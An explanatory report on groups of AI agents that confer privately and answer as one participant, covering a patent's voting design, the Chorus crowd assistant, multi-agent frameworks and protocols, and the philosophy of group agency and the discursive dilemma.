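# Groups of AI agents that take part in a conversation as a single agent

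## What it means for a group of agents to speak as one

Several AI agents can confer in private and then take part in a larger conversation under one name, so that they look like a single participant to everyone else. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cedar are discussing online whether Ana should replace her gas boiler with a heat pump. Ana and Ben are people, and Cedar is a group of four AI agents. When Ana asks for advice, all four agents receive her message and discuss it where she cannot read what they write. Three favour the heat pump. The fourth objects that the house has too little insulation but fails to persuade the others. The group then settles on a reply and posts it under Cedar's name, telling Ana only that a heat pump would suit the house well.

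An agent here is a program that reads messages, decides what to do and replies or acts. Most agents run on a language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. The four agents behind Cedar are its members. A member can also be a person, and Ana would see no difference if one of the four were Ben's sister typing. The members talk to each other in the inner conversation, and the group talks to Ana and Ben in the outer conversation. A component called the facilitator passes Ana's question to the members, keeps their turns in order and sends the reply back, but it has no vote. The group as a whole, called Cedar in this example, is a submind.

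### The word and its two senses

*System and method for collaborative conversational AI* (2022), US patent 11,431,660 by Richard Leeds and Elon Gasper, defines the term "submind." They filed it in September 2021, and it was granted in August 2022. They had in mind the chatbots of the time, some of which handled one narrow subject well, while others could chat about anything but had little knowledge. Developers had tried to combine several chatbots under an overseer, a program that picked one of their candidate responses. Leeds and Gasper objected that such a combination is only as good as its overseer. They proposed removing the overseer, giving the chatbots a shared place to talk, called a forum, and letting them choose the reply among themselves, normally by vote.

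Leeds and Gasper use "submind" for two things. Usually it means any participant in a forum that can both contribute to the discussion and help decide its outcome. In this sense, each of Cedar's four agents would be a submind, and so would Ben's sister. Such subminds are independent entities that together "present themselves as a single AI". But in the next sentence, they add that a submind can be "a forum of collaborators itself controlling a single participant in a higher forum". In this second sense, Cedar is the submind, and the higher forum is the discussion with Ana and Ben.

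The word "submind" can describe both a group and its parts because groups can be nested. Leeds and Gasper call the whole group a collaborative conversational AI (CCAI), and a CCAI can join another forum as a submind, just as a chatbot or a person can. One of their drawings shows a forum with four subminds, one of which is itself a forum with four subminds. Cedar's situation is almost exactly the same. Still, using one word for the whole and its parts makes it hard to even ask how they relate. From here on, "submind" means a group that acts as one participant in a larger conversation, and "member" means anyone who confers inside that group.

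Leeds and Gasper also use two other terms slightly differently. They count anything connected to the forum as a "member", including a temperature sensor that only reports readings, whereas in this report a member has to take part in reaching the reply. Their "facilitator" is close to the one described above, a supporting role with no part in decisions, but they allow variants in which the facilitator breaks a tie. A component that votes is better thought of as a member with extra duties.

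A submind's inner conversation does not have to be secret, either. Leeds and Gasper expect it to be hidden normally, but some of their claims cover systems in which a human can observe part or all of it. If Ana could open a second window and read the four agents' exchange, Cedar would still be a submind, because it would still speak in the discussion as a single agent.

In *Holonic Multi-Agent Systems*, Gerber, Siekmann and Vierke (1999) described agents that give up part of their autonomy and merge into a larger agent, which behaves like a single agent from the outside. They called the result a holon, the philosopher Arthur Koestler's word for something that is both a whole and a part of a larger whole. The members of a holon can keep their own goals as long as these do not contradict the group's, but only the holon has the right to talk to outsiders. In *A Taxonomy of Autonomy in Multiagent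 Organisation*, Schillo and Fischer (2004) divided the holon into a head, which deals with the outside and coordinates the work, and a body, whose members may not represent the group. Other agents treat such a holon like any other agent, and only a closer look may reveal that it contains many agents.

Holon is a wider category than submind, however, because only a submind has to arrive at something to say. Research on holons developed around tasks such as scheduling trucks, where the aim is to divide the labour. On Schillo and Fischer's definition, a group is a holon if its head accepts an order and divides the work among the body, even if the members never discuss what to tell the customer.

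### Four arrangements that resemble it

A submind consists of several agents that settle on a reply together and appear to outsiders under one name. Most software that has several parts and gives one answer does not involve a submind. The agents do not have to agree (Cedar's fourth agent lost the argument), but their views on the reply must count towards it.

If Cedar's four agents had each joined the discussion under its own name, Ana would be in a conversation of six. She would see three agents recommend the heat pump and one advise against it, and she could ask that one about the insulation. Agents that take part this way are a team. They may have conferred beforehand, and may even have agreed on what to say, but each speaks under its own name, so anyone can compare what they say.

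A conversation can also pass from one agent to another. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* uses "handoff" to mean that a specialist agent takes over the conversation and becomes responsible for the next response. This might happen when a billing question turns into a refund request. The company may put its own name on every message, but the customer is talking to one agent at a time, and the billing and refund agents have not decided together what to say.

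Whether a group appears under one name can depend on a line or two of code. Microsoft's documentation for its Agent Framework shows developers how to wrap a researcher, a writer and a reviewer as one "Content Pipeline Agent", which other programs can call like any single agent. Each message it returns can still carry the name of the agent that wrote it, and Microsoft's sample code prints those names. The reader sees three agents if the developer prints the names and one if the developer leaves them out, though the system is the same. It is doubtful that the three agents decide anything together, since the reviewer has the last word. Similarly, in the most egalitarian kind of holon that Schillo and Fischer describe, outsiders can send requests to any member.

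The manager that calls other agents as tools is harder to tell apart from a submind because the two look identical from the outside. OpenAI says that in this pattern the manager "keeps ownership of the reply" while specialists do limited jobs for it. OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, which covers a beta feature of the GPT-5.6 models, gives the example of a code review. A root agent, the one at the top, sends out one agent to check for correctness, one for security and one for missing tests. It then reconciles any duplicate or conflicting findings and returns a single review. Several agents work under one name, but the security agent has no vote on the review. The root agent decides what to do with its findings. If Cedar worked this way, Ana would be getting one agent's opinion, based on some research by three assistants. Leeds and Gasper insist on the same distinction. They call their own design collaborative,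 and they describe a design as merely coordinated if a central program manages the others and chooses among their answers.

xAI's *Multi Agent* documents a borderline case, a beta version of the Grok model that comes close to Cedar. A request launches four or sixteen agents, which discuss the question before a leader agent synthesises the discussion and presents the answer. By default, the user gets only the leader's output. xAI includes the other agents' reasoning and results only on request, and encrypts them. If the leader writes up what the group concluded, the agents have settled on the reply together and left only the wording to one of them, as committees do, but if it may discard the others' conclusions, it is more like a manager with assistants. The documentation contains no rule that binds the leader either way, and a user cannot tell from the answer. It seems fair to count such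 a system as a submind to the extent that the discussion shapes the reply, which is a matter of degree.

A single model that plays several characters is still only one agent. For example, a user can ask a chatbot to write a debate about heat pumps between a plumber, an economist, a climate scientist and a sceptic, ending with their joint verdict. One program reads the question and writes every part, the sceptic has no information that the plumber lacks, and nobody could message the economist and get an answer from her alone.

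The members of a submind can all run on the same model, as they do in OpenAI's multi-agent feature. There, each agent has its own task and its own context, which is the text the model can read when it writes, so one agent may have read a document that another has not. Leeds and Gasper even allow members that are identical except for their starting conditions or an element of chance. Four copies of a model with separate contexts, each able to receive a message and reply to it, are four agents, though the distinction is less clear when all four contexts hold the same text. The four copies may not provide four independent opinions, since they may well share the same blind spots.

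### Minsky's society of mind

The word "submind" also recalls Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986), which explains the mind as many small parts working together. Minsky calls these parts agents, but they are nothing like the agents in Cedar. He writes in the *Prologue* that each agent alone does some simple thing that "needs no mind or thought at all", and that intelligence appears only when agents join in the right ways. The *Glossary and Bibliography* defines an agent as a part or process of the mind "simple enough to understand". Minsky uses a separate word, "agency", for an assembly of parts considered as a unit, regardless of what each part does by itself.

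Singh (2003), in *Examining the Society of Mind*, writes that each of Minsky's agents is about the size of a simple subroutine, a short program that does one job. Minsky and his collaborator Seymour Papert arrived at the idea partly by building a robot that stacked children's blocks, for which they and their students wrote hundreds of small programs with names like Move, See and Grasp. In the simplest case, one agent just switches others on, and the agents do not hold discussions. Singh reports that Minsky and Papert regarded agents as too simple to understand the languages of most other agents. He also warns against picturing these societies as human communities, because people are general-purpose and Minsky's agents are highly specialised.

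The society of mind fails the first question, at least if an agent is something that can read a message and reply to it. Ana could still talk about insulation with Cedar's fourth agent if it were taken out of the group, but nobody could talk to Grasp if it were taken out of the robot. Leeds and Gasper also contrast their society with Minsky's, describing his as an ensemble of components of consciousness and theirs as extending from individual intelligence to the intelligence of groups. That is true but rather vague. The ability to converse distinguishes the two more precisely, and their own requirements already include it, since a chatbot can join one of their forums only if it has basic chat abilities and some means of assessing what the others propose.

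The contrast applies to the 1986 book, not to everything Minsky thought. Singh quotes an unpublished draft from the 1970s in which Minsky and Papert wrote of "sub-persons" inside the mind and of inner discussions that "really happen", which sounds much more like Cedar. Singh also describes Minsky's scheme for larger agencies to pass structured descriptions to one another in a kind of internal language. Programmers have since made the terms more confusing. AG2's *SocietyOfMindAgent*, a software component that AG2 is phasing out, takes its name from Minsky's title but is much closer to a submind. It is a group chat that appears to the outside world as a single agent.

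Suppose Ana buys the heat pump and her house is cold all winter. She will want to raise this with Cedar, but it is not obvious what that would mean. Is Cedar one agent that held an opinion and gave it, or just a name for four agents? Who said the heat pump would suit the house: the member that wrote the sentence, the three that backed it, or the person who set up the group? And what became of the fourth agent, which was right about the insulation but whose objection Ana never saw?

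## How the group arrives at one reply

What Ana can conclude from Cedar's reply depends on how the four agents produced it. Most systems of this kind use one of two aggregation rules, which are ways of turning the members' views into one reply. In some systems, the members propose replies and vote on them, so Ana reads a text that one of them wrote. In others, a language model called a summarising model reads the inner conversation and writes its own reply, so Ana may read a sentence that no member wrote.

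### Choosing by vote

Leeds and Gasper divide the vote into four phases: propose, discuss, decide and deliver. A facilitator they call the proctor posts the user's latest message in the forum and asks the members for proposals. It then opens a discussion, where members can comment on the proposals, argue for their own or try to make deals. Next, it calls a vote, counts the results and posts the winning text in the outer conversation. The user's answer starts the next cycle.

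Leeds and Gasper's sample program allows 30 seconds for each phase, so a single reply could take two minutes. The proctor can close a phase early, for example once all but one member has made a proposal, and it can skip the discussion. Leeds and Gasper found that eight members was a useful target on the computers of the time.

Under the basic rules, each member has one vote, and the proposal with the most votes wins even without a majority. Members can't vote for their own proposals. If they could, seven members who each preferred their own text would tie every time. Members must therefore judge each other's proposals. Even a simple chatbot can do this by voting for the text most similar to its own.

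Leeds and Gasper work through an example with a group of six chatbots and one person, Hugh. The AI has said hello, the user has answered "Hi!", and the group has to say something next.

| Member | Proposal | Votes for | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ima | "I am a computer AI." | Terry | Terry won the previous round |
| Terry | "Talk?" | Alicia | Her proposal is the shortest after his own |
| Wiz | A note that HI is a greeting and also short for Hawaii | Ima | Not stated, but Wiz favours facts |
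| Eliza | "Can you tell me what's on your mind?" | Terry | She likes questions, and his is the shortest |
| Ned | "Want to be my friend?" | Ned (void) | He considers his own proposal the friendliest |
| Hugh | "Do you chat here often?" | Eliza | Not stated |
| Alicia | "Let's talk!" | Terry | His wording is closest to hers |

The proctor disregards Ned's vote because he voted for himself. Of the six valid votes, three are for Terry and one each for Alicia, Ima and Eliza, so Terry's reply, "Talk?", wins. (Leeds and Gasper write that seven votes remain, but this must be a mistake, since seven includes Ned's.) In the outer conversation, the user sees that one word from a speaker called "AI" and answers "Sure!" Terry wrote the word, but whether he is its only author is a separate question.

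The vote was close. Terry won with three of the six votes, so a rule that required a majority would have produced no winner. During the discussion, Alicia said she planned to vote for Terry but was open to persuasion, and nobody tried to change her mind. If Hugh had persuaded her to back Eliza's question, Terry and Eliza would have had two votes each. One of Leeds and Gasper's tie-breaking rules gives the win to someone who did not win last time. Terry had won the previous round, so under that rule Eliza would presumably have won this one, and the AI would have asked what was on the user's mind. Leeds and Gasper also suggest dropping any proposal with no more than one vote and voting again, or bringing in more members until there is a clear result.

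The three members who backed "Talk?" did so for different reasons. Ima copied the last result, Eliza picked a short question, and Alicia picked words like her own. None of them considered whether it was a good answer to "Hi!". These are toy chatbots that Leeds and Gasper use for teaching. Members running on a modern language model would have better reasons, but the tally would look the same. If three of Cedar's agents vote for the heat pump, one may do so because of running costs and another because of emissions, and Ana cannot learn this from the count alone.

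Some of the optional rules would make the votes even less informative. Leeds and Gasper suggest that a scorekeeper could award reputation points for voting for the winner as well as for proposing the winning text. A forum could also expel members that rarely or never back a winning proposal. And members could trade votes, with one supporting another's proposal in return for support in the next round. Under such rules, a member often does best by voting for the text it expects the others to choose, so its vote is weaker evidence of what it thinks of the text.

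A vote can also select only from what the members have proposed. Suppose three of Cedar's agents each write that a heat pump would suit the house, and the fourth writes that the house needs insulation. The best advice may be to insulate first and then buy the heat pump, but that answer cannot win unless a member proposes it. Leeds and Gasper allow more elaborate versions, in which members amend or withdraw proposals during the discussion, or vote for a combination in which one text follows another. They also let the facilitator adjust the style of the winning text, for example by making it friendlier or less wordy, so the user may read something slightly different from what the members voted on.

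### Chorus, a crowd that answered as one person

People had already tried this with human members. In *Speaking With the Crowd* (2012), Lasecki, Wesley and colleagues introduced Chorus, which they described as "a crowd acting as a single agent". A user chatted with what seemed to be one assistant but was actually a group of crowd workers, people who do short tasks online for small payments. Their 2013 paper, *Chorus*, described a fuller version, which they tested with 12 users and 100 workers. Chorus fits the definition of a submind, except that its members were all people.

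Chorus showed proposals in a shared window, where workers could vote for them and change or withdraw their votes at any time instead of voting in rounds. It sent a proposal to the user as soon as a majority of the connected workers supported it. When a worker disconnected, Chorus deleted that worker's votes. Otherwise workers could have voted for a poor text and then left, which would have lowered the number of votes it needed. Under this rule, "Talk?" would not have gone out, because it had three supporters among seven members and needed four. Chorus could wait until workers changed their minds or proposed something better, or send several messages in a row if several won majorities, whereas Leeds and Gasper's basic cycle produces one reply per turn.

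Chorus paid three cents for proposing a text that won, one cent for voting for a winner and a fiftieth of a cent for any other interaction. Workers could contribute at most three times per user message, so that they would not flood the window. Lasecki and colleagues noted that if a worker suggested a restaurant called John's Grill to someone with a seafood allergy, the others might approve it without checking the menu, because Chorus did not pay them for checking. Leeds and Gasper's scorekeeper has much the same problem, because it also rewards a member for being on the winning side.

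Workers came and went during a conversation, so Chorus also needed a memory that did not depend on any of them. It showed them a list of important facts from the current conversation and earlier ones. In one scenario, a mother asks for a present for a five-year-old, and the workers pass over expensive suggestions because the list records that she usually spends about twenty dollars. At first, the same workers answered questions and maintained the list, but this proved too much for them, so the researchers had a separate group maintain it. They then tested whether new workers could take over a conversation using notes the researchers had prepared. In eight of ten conversations, the workers used the stored facts unprompted, and in the other two, the user had to remind them. This suggests that a group can continue a conversation even if none of its current members was there at the start.

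An early version of Chorus answered 84.6% of queries correctly, and in the 2013 experiments the crowd fully addressed about 93% of users' questions. Users got the information they wanted in all 24 sessions with a crowd, whereas a worker answering alone failed in a third of sessions by not responding or by running out of time.

The advantage probably came from having several people look for an answer at once, rather than from the vote. Workers voted in only 12 of the 24 crowd sessions. In the other 12, Chorus passed on every proposal as it arrived, and those users also got what they wanted. However, 12 sessions of each kind is too few to be sure.

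Voting mainly improved the messages users saw during the conversation. The researchers judged 88.3% of the 960 messages to be on topic, compared with 95.6% of those Chorus accepted. When a user asked about Houston and one confused worker kept suggesting places in Boston, the other workers did not select those messages. Voting added little delay. Users waited an average of about 50 seconds for a first response with voting, 45 without it, and 103 with a single worker.

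But the vote also kept many relevant messages from the user. Chorus accepted only 68.6% of messages. If these percentages all refer to the same messages, then for every 100 messages, the vote rejected about 23 that were on topic and only about 9 that were off topic or otherwise unusable. Many of the 23 were probably duplicates, because several workers would have looked up the same thing. Still, the user could not tell whether a rejected message repeated the accepted one or contradicted it.

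The group sometimes failed to sound like a single agent. In one conversation about lasagna, the assistant offered a recipe, asked whether it contained mushrooms, and then answered its own question. One worker had apparently meant the question for the worker who found the recipe, but the others voted to send it to the user.

*Is there anything else I can help you with?* (2017) describes the public deployment of Chorus through Google Hangouts, a chat service available on computers, phones and smartwatches. Huang (2020), in *Crowd-Powered Conversational Assistant*, reports on a later five-month deployment with 80 users, in which four chatbots proposed replies alongside the workers and a fifth program voted. The automated replies were chosen 12.44% of the time, and workers had to cast 13.81% fewer votes. People and programs were already choosing replies together before Leeds and Gasper filed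 their patent, although people still did most of the work.

### Writing by summary

In AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building groups of agents, a component called SocietyOfMindAgent lets a group reply as a single agent without holding a vote. AG2 grew out of an earlier version of AutoGen, so its component of the same name works in much the same way.

Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_agentchat.agents._society_of_mind_agent* defines a component that starts an inner team when a message arrives from the outer conversation. In Microsoft's example, a writer drafts a short story and an editor criticises it, and they take turns until the editor writes "APPROVE". The component then gives the members' chat messages to a language model, with a prompt that describes them as a transcript of work by "you and your team" and requests a standalone response "without mentioning any of the intermediate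 discussion". It sends the result to the outer conversation under its own name. In the example, another agent in the outer conversation then translates the story into Spanish.

The summarising model can combine the writer's plot with the editor's corrections, which a vote between two drafts could not do. In Cedar's case, it could write that Ana should insulate first, even if no member had proposed that as a reply. But the code doesn't require it to follow the members' conclusion or to mention an objection that the others rejected. It also doesn't receive the user's request unless a member repeats it, so it may have to infer the question from the discussion.

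After sending the reply, the component resets the inner team, which clears the members' discussion. Without a reset, according to Microsoft's tutorial, a team can use the context of one task when it starts the next. The component keeps the messages it received from outside and passes them to the team next time, but it does not keep its own reply. If Ana asked a Cedar built this way why it had recommended a heat pump, the members would see her old question and her new one, but not their earlier discussion or their answer, unless someone quoted the answer. They would have to come up with a reason on the spot, and it might have nothing to do with the original one.

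The developers had practical reasons for hiding the inner conversation. According to AG2, it lets them build groups out of other groups without exposing all the complexity. It also means outside agents don't have to find the answer in a long group chat, where the last message may be a sign-off or may refer to a script they never saw. If the inner conversation becomes too long for a model to read, the component can catch the error and recover. In AG2's example, an agent asks when Microsoft's shares traded above $370 in 2024. One agent in the group writes a program to find out and another runs it, but the agent that asked receives a single message that doesn't mention the program. AG2 still prints the inner discussion on the developer's console, where people can read it.

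A summary is only the default. AG2's *agentchat.contrib.society_of_mind_agent* explains that developers can replace the prompt or supply their own function to extract or prepare the reply. If they configure no language model for this step, the component returns the last message of the inner conversation, so whichever member speaks last determines the group's reply, even if the others disagree. These versions look the same to an outsider, but they give members very different amounts of influence.

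### When the wall between the conversations failed

Microsoft's version had a fault that let the inner team's messages stop the outer team's conversation. A team of agents needs a test for when to stop, such as a maximum number of messages or the appearance of a certain word. SocietyOfMindAgent attached its members' messages to its reply, and the outer team added them to its own record and applied its stopping test to them. If both teams had been set to stop at the word "APPROVE", the inner editor could have ended the outer conversation by approving a draft.

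Microsoft's *Improve SocietyOfMindAgent message handling* (pull request 6142) describes the fault and includes a test that shows the effect of the repair. In the test, a user asks a group of two agents to count to 10. Before the repair, the result contained four messages: one from the user, one from each member and one from the group. Afterwards it contained only the user's message and the group's. The repair entered the code on 4 April 2025, according to the package history of AutoGen (2025).

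The same repair also corrected the input to the summarising model. After running the inner team, the component had prompted the model to expect a transcript of the team's work but gave it only the messages from outside. The members' discussion therefore had no influence on the model's summary.

A user would have been unlikely to notice the fault, since a language model can often write a plausible answer without input from other agents. If Cedar had run on this version, its four agents could have debated insulation at length, and Ana would have read an answer from a fifth program that had received none of the debate. Such a group does not count as a submind. The fault also shows that a log of a lively discussion among the agents is weak evidence that the discussion shaped the answer, so someone has to check what the summarising model received.

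Earlier code distinguished incoming messages from the members' own by counting messages, and Microsoft reports that this broke when the team's structure changed. A later version lets developers specify whether incoming messages should appear in the stream.

Neither component is likely to last under its present name. AutoGen now relies on its community for maintenance and recommends the Microsoft Agent Framework for new projects. AG2 is phasing out its own version and recommends its group chat patterns instead. However, the basic design is still common in newer frameworks and commercial products.

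### What crosses the boundary

A group could show an outsider four things from its internal conversation: the members' names, the text they agreed on, their votes, and the transcript. Designs differ greatly in which of these the outsider sees.

Leeds and Gasper's forum normally shows outsiders only the winning text and a name for the whole group, though it can keep a human-readable log of the votes and discussion. Chorus worked much the same way in its standard form, which the researchers called Filter. They also tried a version called Suggest, in which the user saw several proposals while the workers were still choosing. Even Filter accidentally revealed a little about the workers' discussion, because it displayed a typing indicator whenever there was a proposal the user had not yet seen. An indicator that appeared and then vanished could mean that the workers had considered a proposal and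 dropped it. But Lasecki and colleagues wrote that developers must make users aware that people, and not just software, are behind the assistant, so that users can decide what to tell it.

SocietyOfMindAgent leaves the inner messages out of its reply, but its streaming mode emits each one as the team produces it. Developers can use this mode to watch and record all of these messages. The person talking to the agent sees only what the developer chooses to display.

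The Microsoft Agent Framework is more open. When a developer using its Python version wraps a group as one agent, the wrapper passes on the final answer and any messages that the group has labelled as intermediate. It marks these messages as reasoning, so that a program can tell them apart from the answer, and drops all other internal events. A program that reads only the text of the response gets just the answer, and has to look through the reasoning items to find the rest. Many users will never see the intermediate messages, because the programmer of the outer application used only the response text, which is the simplest way to get the answer.

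Some arrangements in the same framework do not merge the agents' replies. In one example from *Introduction to Microsoft Agent Framework*, a researcher, a marketer and a legal reviewer comment on the launch of an electric bike at the same time. The program then prints every message with its author's name, so a user would get three opinions and have to reconcile them. To turn these agents into a submind, the developer would have to add an aggregation rule.

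Agent2Agent, or A2A, is a protocol that lets agents from different developers delegate work to each other. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that A2A treats the agent receiving a request as opaque. The requesting agent gets a card describing what the other agent can do, an identifier for the task, updates on the task's state, and the finished work, which A2A calls an artifact. The two agents can also exchange messages, but the requesting agent does not get the other's tools, memory, model or internal plan.

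The A2A specification lists this as a guiding principle called "Opaque Execution", under which agents can cooperate without sharing their internal thoughts. The A2A project's introduction justifies it as a way to improve security and protect intellectual property, which is sensible when two agents belong to rival companies. But opacity also means that a group of four agents behind one card can look exactly like a single agent. Cedar could include its vote count or whole transcript in a message or an artifact, since both can carry any text, but it does not have to reveal that there was a vote.

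In two commercial products of 2026, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's multi-agent feature, one agent reads what the others produced and writes the only text that the user normally sees. Leeds and Gasper treated voting as the normal way to reach a reply, but these products use a single writer instead.

This matters even to someone who later obtains the full record. After a vote, anyone who knows the rules can recount the ballots and check that the right text won, as with Ned's void vote. If a model summarized the discussion instead, a reader can compare the discussion with the reply but can't recalculate the reply from it. They can look for statements that no member made and for agreed points that the reply omits, but they can't tell from the text alone which member's argument influenced the model.

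The table shows what each design lets outsiders see in its usual form.

| Design | Name on the reply | Text of the reply | Votes | Inner messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds and Gasper's forum | The group's | The winning proposal, perhaps restyled | Hidden | Usually hidden, but a log can keep them |
| Chorus (Filter version) | The group's | Any proposal with majority support | Hidden | Visible only to workers |
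| Microsoft's SocietyOfMindAgent | The group's | A summarising model's own text | None | Absent from the reply, but available to developers as a stream |
| Microsoft Agent Framework (Python) | Members' names available | The group's final output | None by default | Intermediate messages included, marked as reasoning |
| Agent2Agent | The one on the agent's card | Whatever the group sends | Up to the group | Up to the group |
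| Grok's multi-agent version | One name | The leader agent's own text | None documented | On request, encrypted |

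## When a group counts as one agent

When Ana complains to Cedar about her cold house, she will probably assume that she is dealing with one agent. There is a short argument that she is entitled to do so. Cedar gives one reply under one name, and people are entitled to treat anything that does this as one agent. So whatever they know about single agents is also true of Cedar. If an agent working alone remembers its advice, believes what it says and puts safety first, Ana can expect the same of Cedar.

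Cedar gives one reply under one name, which is part of what makes it a submind. But the rest of the argument is weaker, because a shared name isn't enough to make a group an agent, and even a group that qualifies can behave quite differently from its members.

### More than a name

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List gives three conditions for being an agent, building on a book he wrote with Philip Pettit. An agent has states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs, and states that represent how it would like things to be, which serve as its goals. It can also act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs. For example, a person who wants tea and believes there is some in the kitchen goes there to get it. List thinks companies, courts and robots can meet these conditions too.

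Sharing a name does not make a group one agent. Suppose a program forwarded each of Ana's questions to four strangers, picked one answer at random and posted it as Cedar. Ana would always get one reply under one name, but Monday's answer would not help her predict Tuesday's, and it would be pointless to ask what Cedar thought.

List also uses a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which is to treat a thing as if it had beliefs and goals and see whether that helps to explain and predict what it does. This works for people and animals but not for volcanoes. List argues that it also works for firms and states, because social scientists cannot explain their behaviour properly without it. He reasons that if a good explanation needs a property, we have provisional grounds for thinking the property is real. Pedestrians who happen to be in the same street fail the test as a group. Cooperation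 isn't enough either. When workers strike together, List still counts only the individual workers as agents.

On this view, the members of a group agent can disagree about its aims and how to achieve them, as long as outsiders still need to treat the group as an agent to make sense of what it does. The fourth agent's objection to the heat pump therefore doesn't stop Cedar from being one agent. Inconsistent replies from Cedar would be a bigger problem, because Ana could not use one reply to predict the next. A group can give inconsistent replies even when every member is consistent.

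### The discursive dilemma

Suppose three agents speak as Linden, a submind that advises a software company on releasing updates. The company's rule is to deploy an update if it is both tested and reversible, and otherwise to hold it. The members, A, B and C, all accept the rule but disagree about the facts.

| Member | Tested? | Reversible? | Deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
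| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A manager asks Linden whether the update is tested, whether it is reversible, and whether the company should deploy it. Linden votes on each question and answers yes, yes and no, each time by a majority of two to one. Each member has applied the rule correctly, yet Linden has accepted both conditions for deployment and advised against it. If the manager asks why, Linden has no good explanation. B would say that the update can't be reversed and C that it hasn't been tested, but Linden has just told the manager that it is both tested and reversible.

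Legal scholars first noticed this pattern in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) repeats one of their examples, in which three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. One majority finds that there was a valid contract, and another finds that the defendant's conduct breached it. But only one judge accepts both claims, so a majority finds the defendant not liable. List and Pettit call the problem the discursive dilemma, because it can arise in any group that reasons its way to a conclusion.

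A majority of a group can accept each reason for doing something even when every member opposes doing it. In another of their examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do it if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these points, so two of the three accept each point, but all three oppose the sacrifice.

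Leeds and Gasper's forum can also have this problem, even though its members vote on whole texts. If the manager asked all three questions in one message, the winning text would come from a single member and would be as consistent as that member. But people usually ask one thing at a time, and a different member's text can win each round. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and must decide in September whether to cut spending elsewhere. Its earlier votes restrict what it can sensibly decide, whatever the majority would now prefer. A submind that votes on every reply faces the same restriction, but over a shorter time.

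### Why a better voting rule does not solve it

List and Pettit proved that other voting rules share this problem with majority voting. Their theorem concerns a group of at least two members who judge at least two separate propositions, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim. Each member's judgments are complete (for each proposition, the member accepts either it or its negation), consistent (the member never accepts both) and deductively closed (the member accepts whatever follows from the propositions it accepts). List and Pettit asked whether any rule could turn such judgments into group judgments with the same three properties and also meet three further conditions.

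Universal domain requires the rule to work for every combination of views that rational members could hold. Anonymity requires the result to stay the same if two members swap views. Systematicity requires the group's judgment on each proposition to depend only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition. The theorem is that no rule meeting all three conditions always produces complete, consistent and deductively closed group judgments.

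Linden's case shows why. If the rule treats all members equally and all propositions equally, only the number of supporters can matter. "Tested", "reversible" and "not both" each have two supporters, so Linden must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, it must accept "both" to be complete, because it has rejected "not both". But "both" implies "tested", which it has also rejected.

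The same argument works for any larger odd number of members, because we can add members in pairs, one who accepts everything and one who accepts neither condition. With an even number, the members can split equally between "both" and "not both", and then the group must accept both of these judgments or neither. The result is the same whether the rule requires a simple majority, two thirds or unanimity.

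A group can avoid the problem by giving up one of the conditions. Linden could vote only on whether the update is tested and whether it is reversible, and derive its recommendation from the results. This gives up systematicity, because the members no longer vote on the recommendation itself. Linden would advise the company to deploy, against the judgment of two of its three members, and the employees in the other example would make a sacrifice that all of them oppose. The members also have to agree on which propositions come first, and List and Pettit see no independent way to identify them. A member who is surer that the update is dangerous than of any particular reason could fairly start from that judgment and conclude that the update must be either untested or irreversible.

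Giving up anonymity is simpler. If B has the final word, Linden's judgments are B's, so they are as consistent as B is. List and Pettit suggest a milder version in which one member decides only when the votes clash, perhaps with a right of appeal for the others. But if B's view always prevails, A and C are only advisers, and Linden is closer to a manager with assistants than to a submind. A summarising model can have much the same power, without anyone intending it, if it favours one member to produce a tidy answer.

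The members could also talk until their views are easier to combine, which gives up universal domain. They wouldn't have to agree on everything, as long as they could stand in a line so that, on each question, everyone who answers yes is on one side of everyone who answers no. With an odd number of members, the majority then agrees with the middle member on every question, so the group is as consistent as that member. Linden's members can't form such a line, because each of them is alone on one of the three questions and would have to stand at an end, and a line has only two ends. Discussion might change their minds, but it isn't guaranteed to.

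Finally, Linden could give up completeness and answer only when support is strong. List and Pettit report that a group avoids contradictions on k questions if it accepts only what more than (k − 1)/k of its members support. Linden faces three questions, so it needs more than two thirds, which in a group of three means everyone. No answer has unanimous support, so Linden would have nothing to tell the company. List and Pettit expect most groups with such a demanding rule to get very little done.

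The theorem proves that every such rule fails for some combination of views, but not that such combinations are common. Members that run on the same model and mostly agree may rarely produce one. People contradict themselves too, and we still treat them as agents, so a group that votes question by question is perhaps best seen as an agent that occasionally contradicts itself. However, a person can find the mistake by checking her own beliefs, whereas A, B and C could each check theirs and find nothing wrong.

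### Whether a group can assert what no member believes

Like the employees, a group that derives its conclusions from premises can recommend something that no member believes. It is less clear whether the group itself has then made a statement or only produced words.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey holds that groups can assert things in two ways. The members can do it together, as when two scientists write an article, or a spokesperson can do it for them. In *Group Assertions and Group Lies*, Marsili (2023) sets out Lackey's definition of the second kind before criticising it. The spokesperson must reasonably intend to convey information through the content of what they communicate, have authority to speak for the group on that subject, and be using that authority at the time. A company lawyer who gossips with her husband over dinner isn't using her authority, so she speaks only for herself.

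In Lackey's main example, a tobacco company tells its spokesperson to maintain that smoking is safe, no matter what. A journalist asks about a disease that nobody at the company has heard of, and the spokesperson replies that smoking does not cause it. Lackey concludes that the company has asserted this, although none of its members believes it or has considered it. She does not think the spokesperson has asserted it, because the spokesperson's job is to present the company's view, whatever he or she believes. Townsend, another philosopher who writes on group assertion, accepts her case for attributing the statement to the group itself.

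Lackey does not extend this to belief, because a group can authorise someone to speak for it but not to believe something for it. If Cedar's summarising model has authority to speak for the group about heating and tells Ana to insulate first, Cedar may have asserted something that no member proposed. That assertion does not show what any of the four agents believes. Ana normally takes a sincere statement as a sign of what the speaker thinks, but with Cedar that inference could be wrong even though nobody set out to mislead her.

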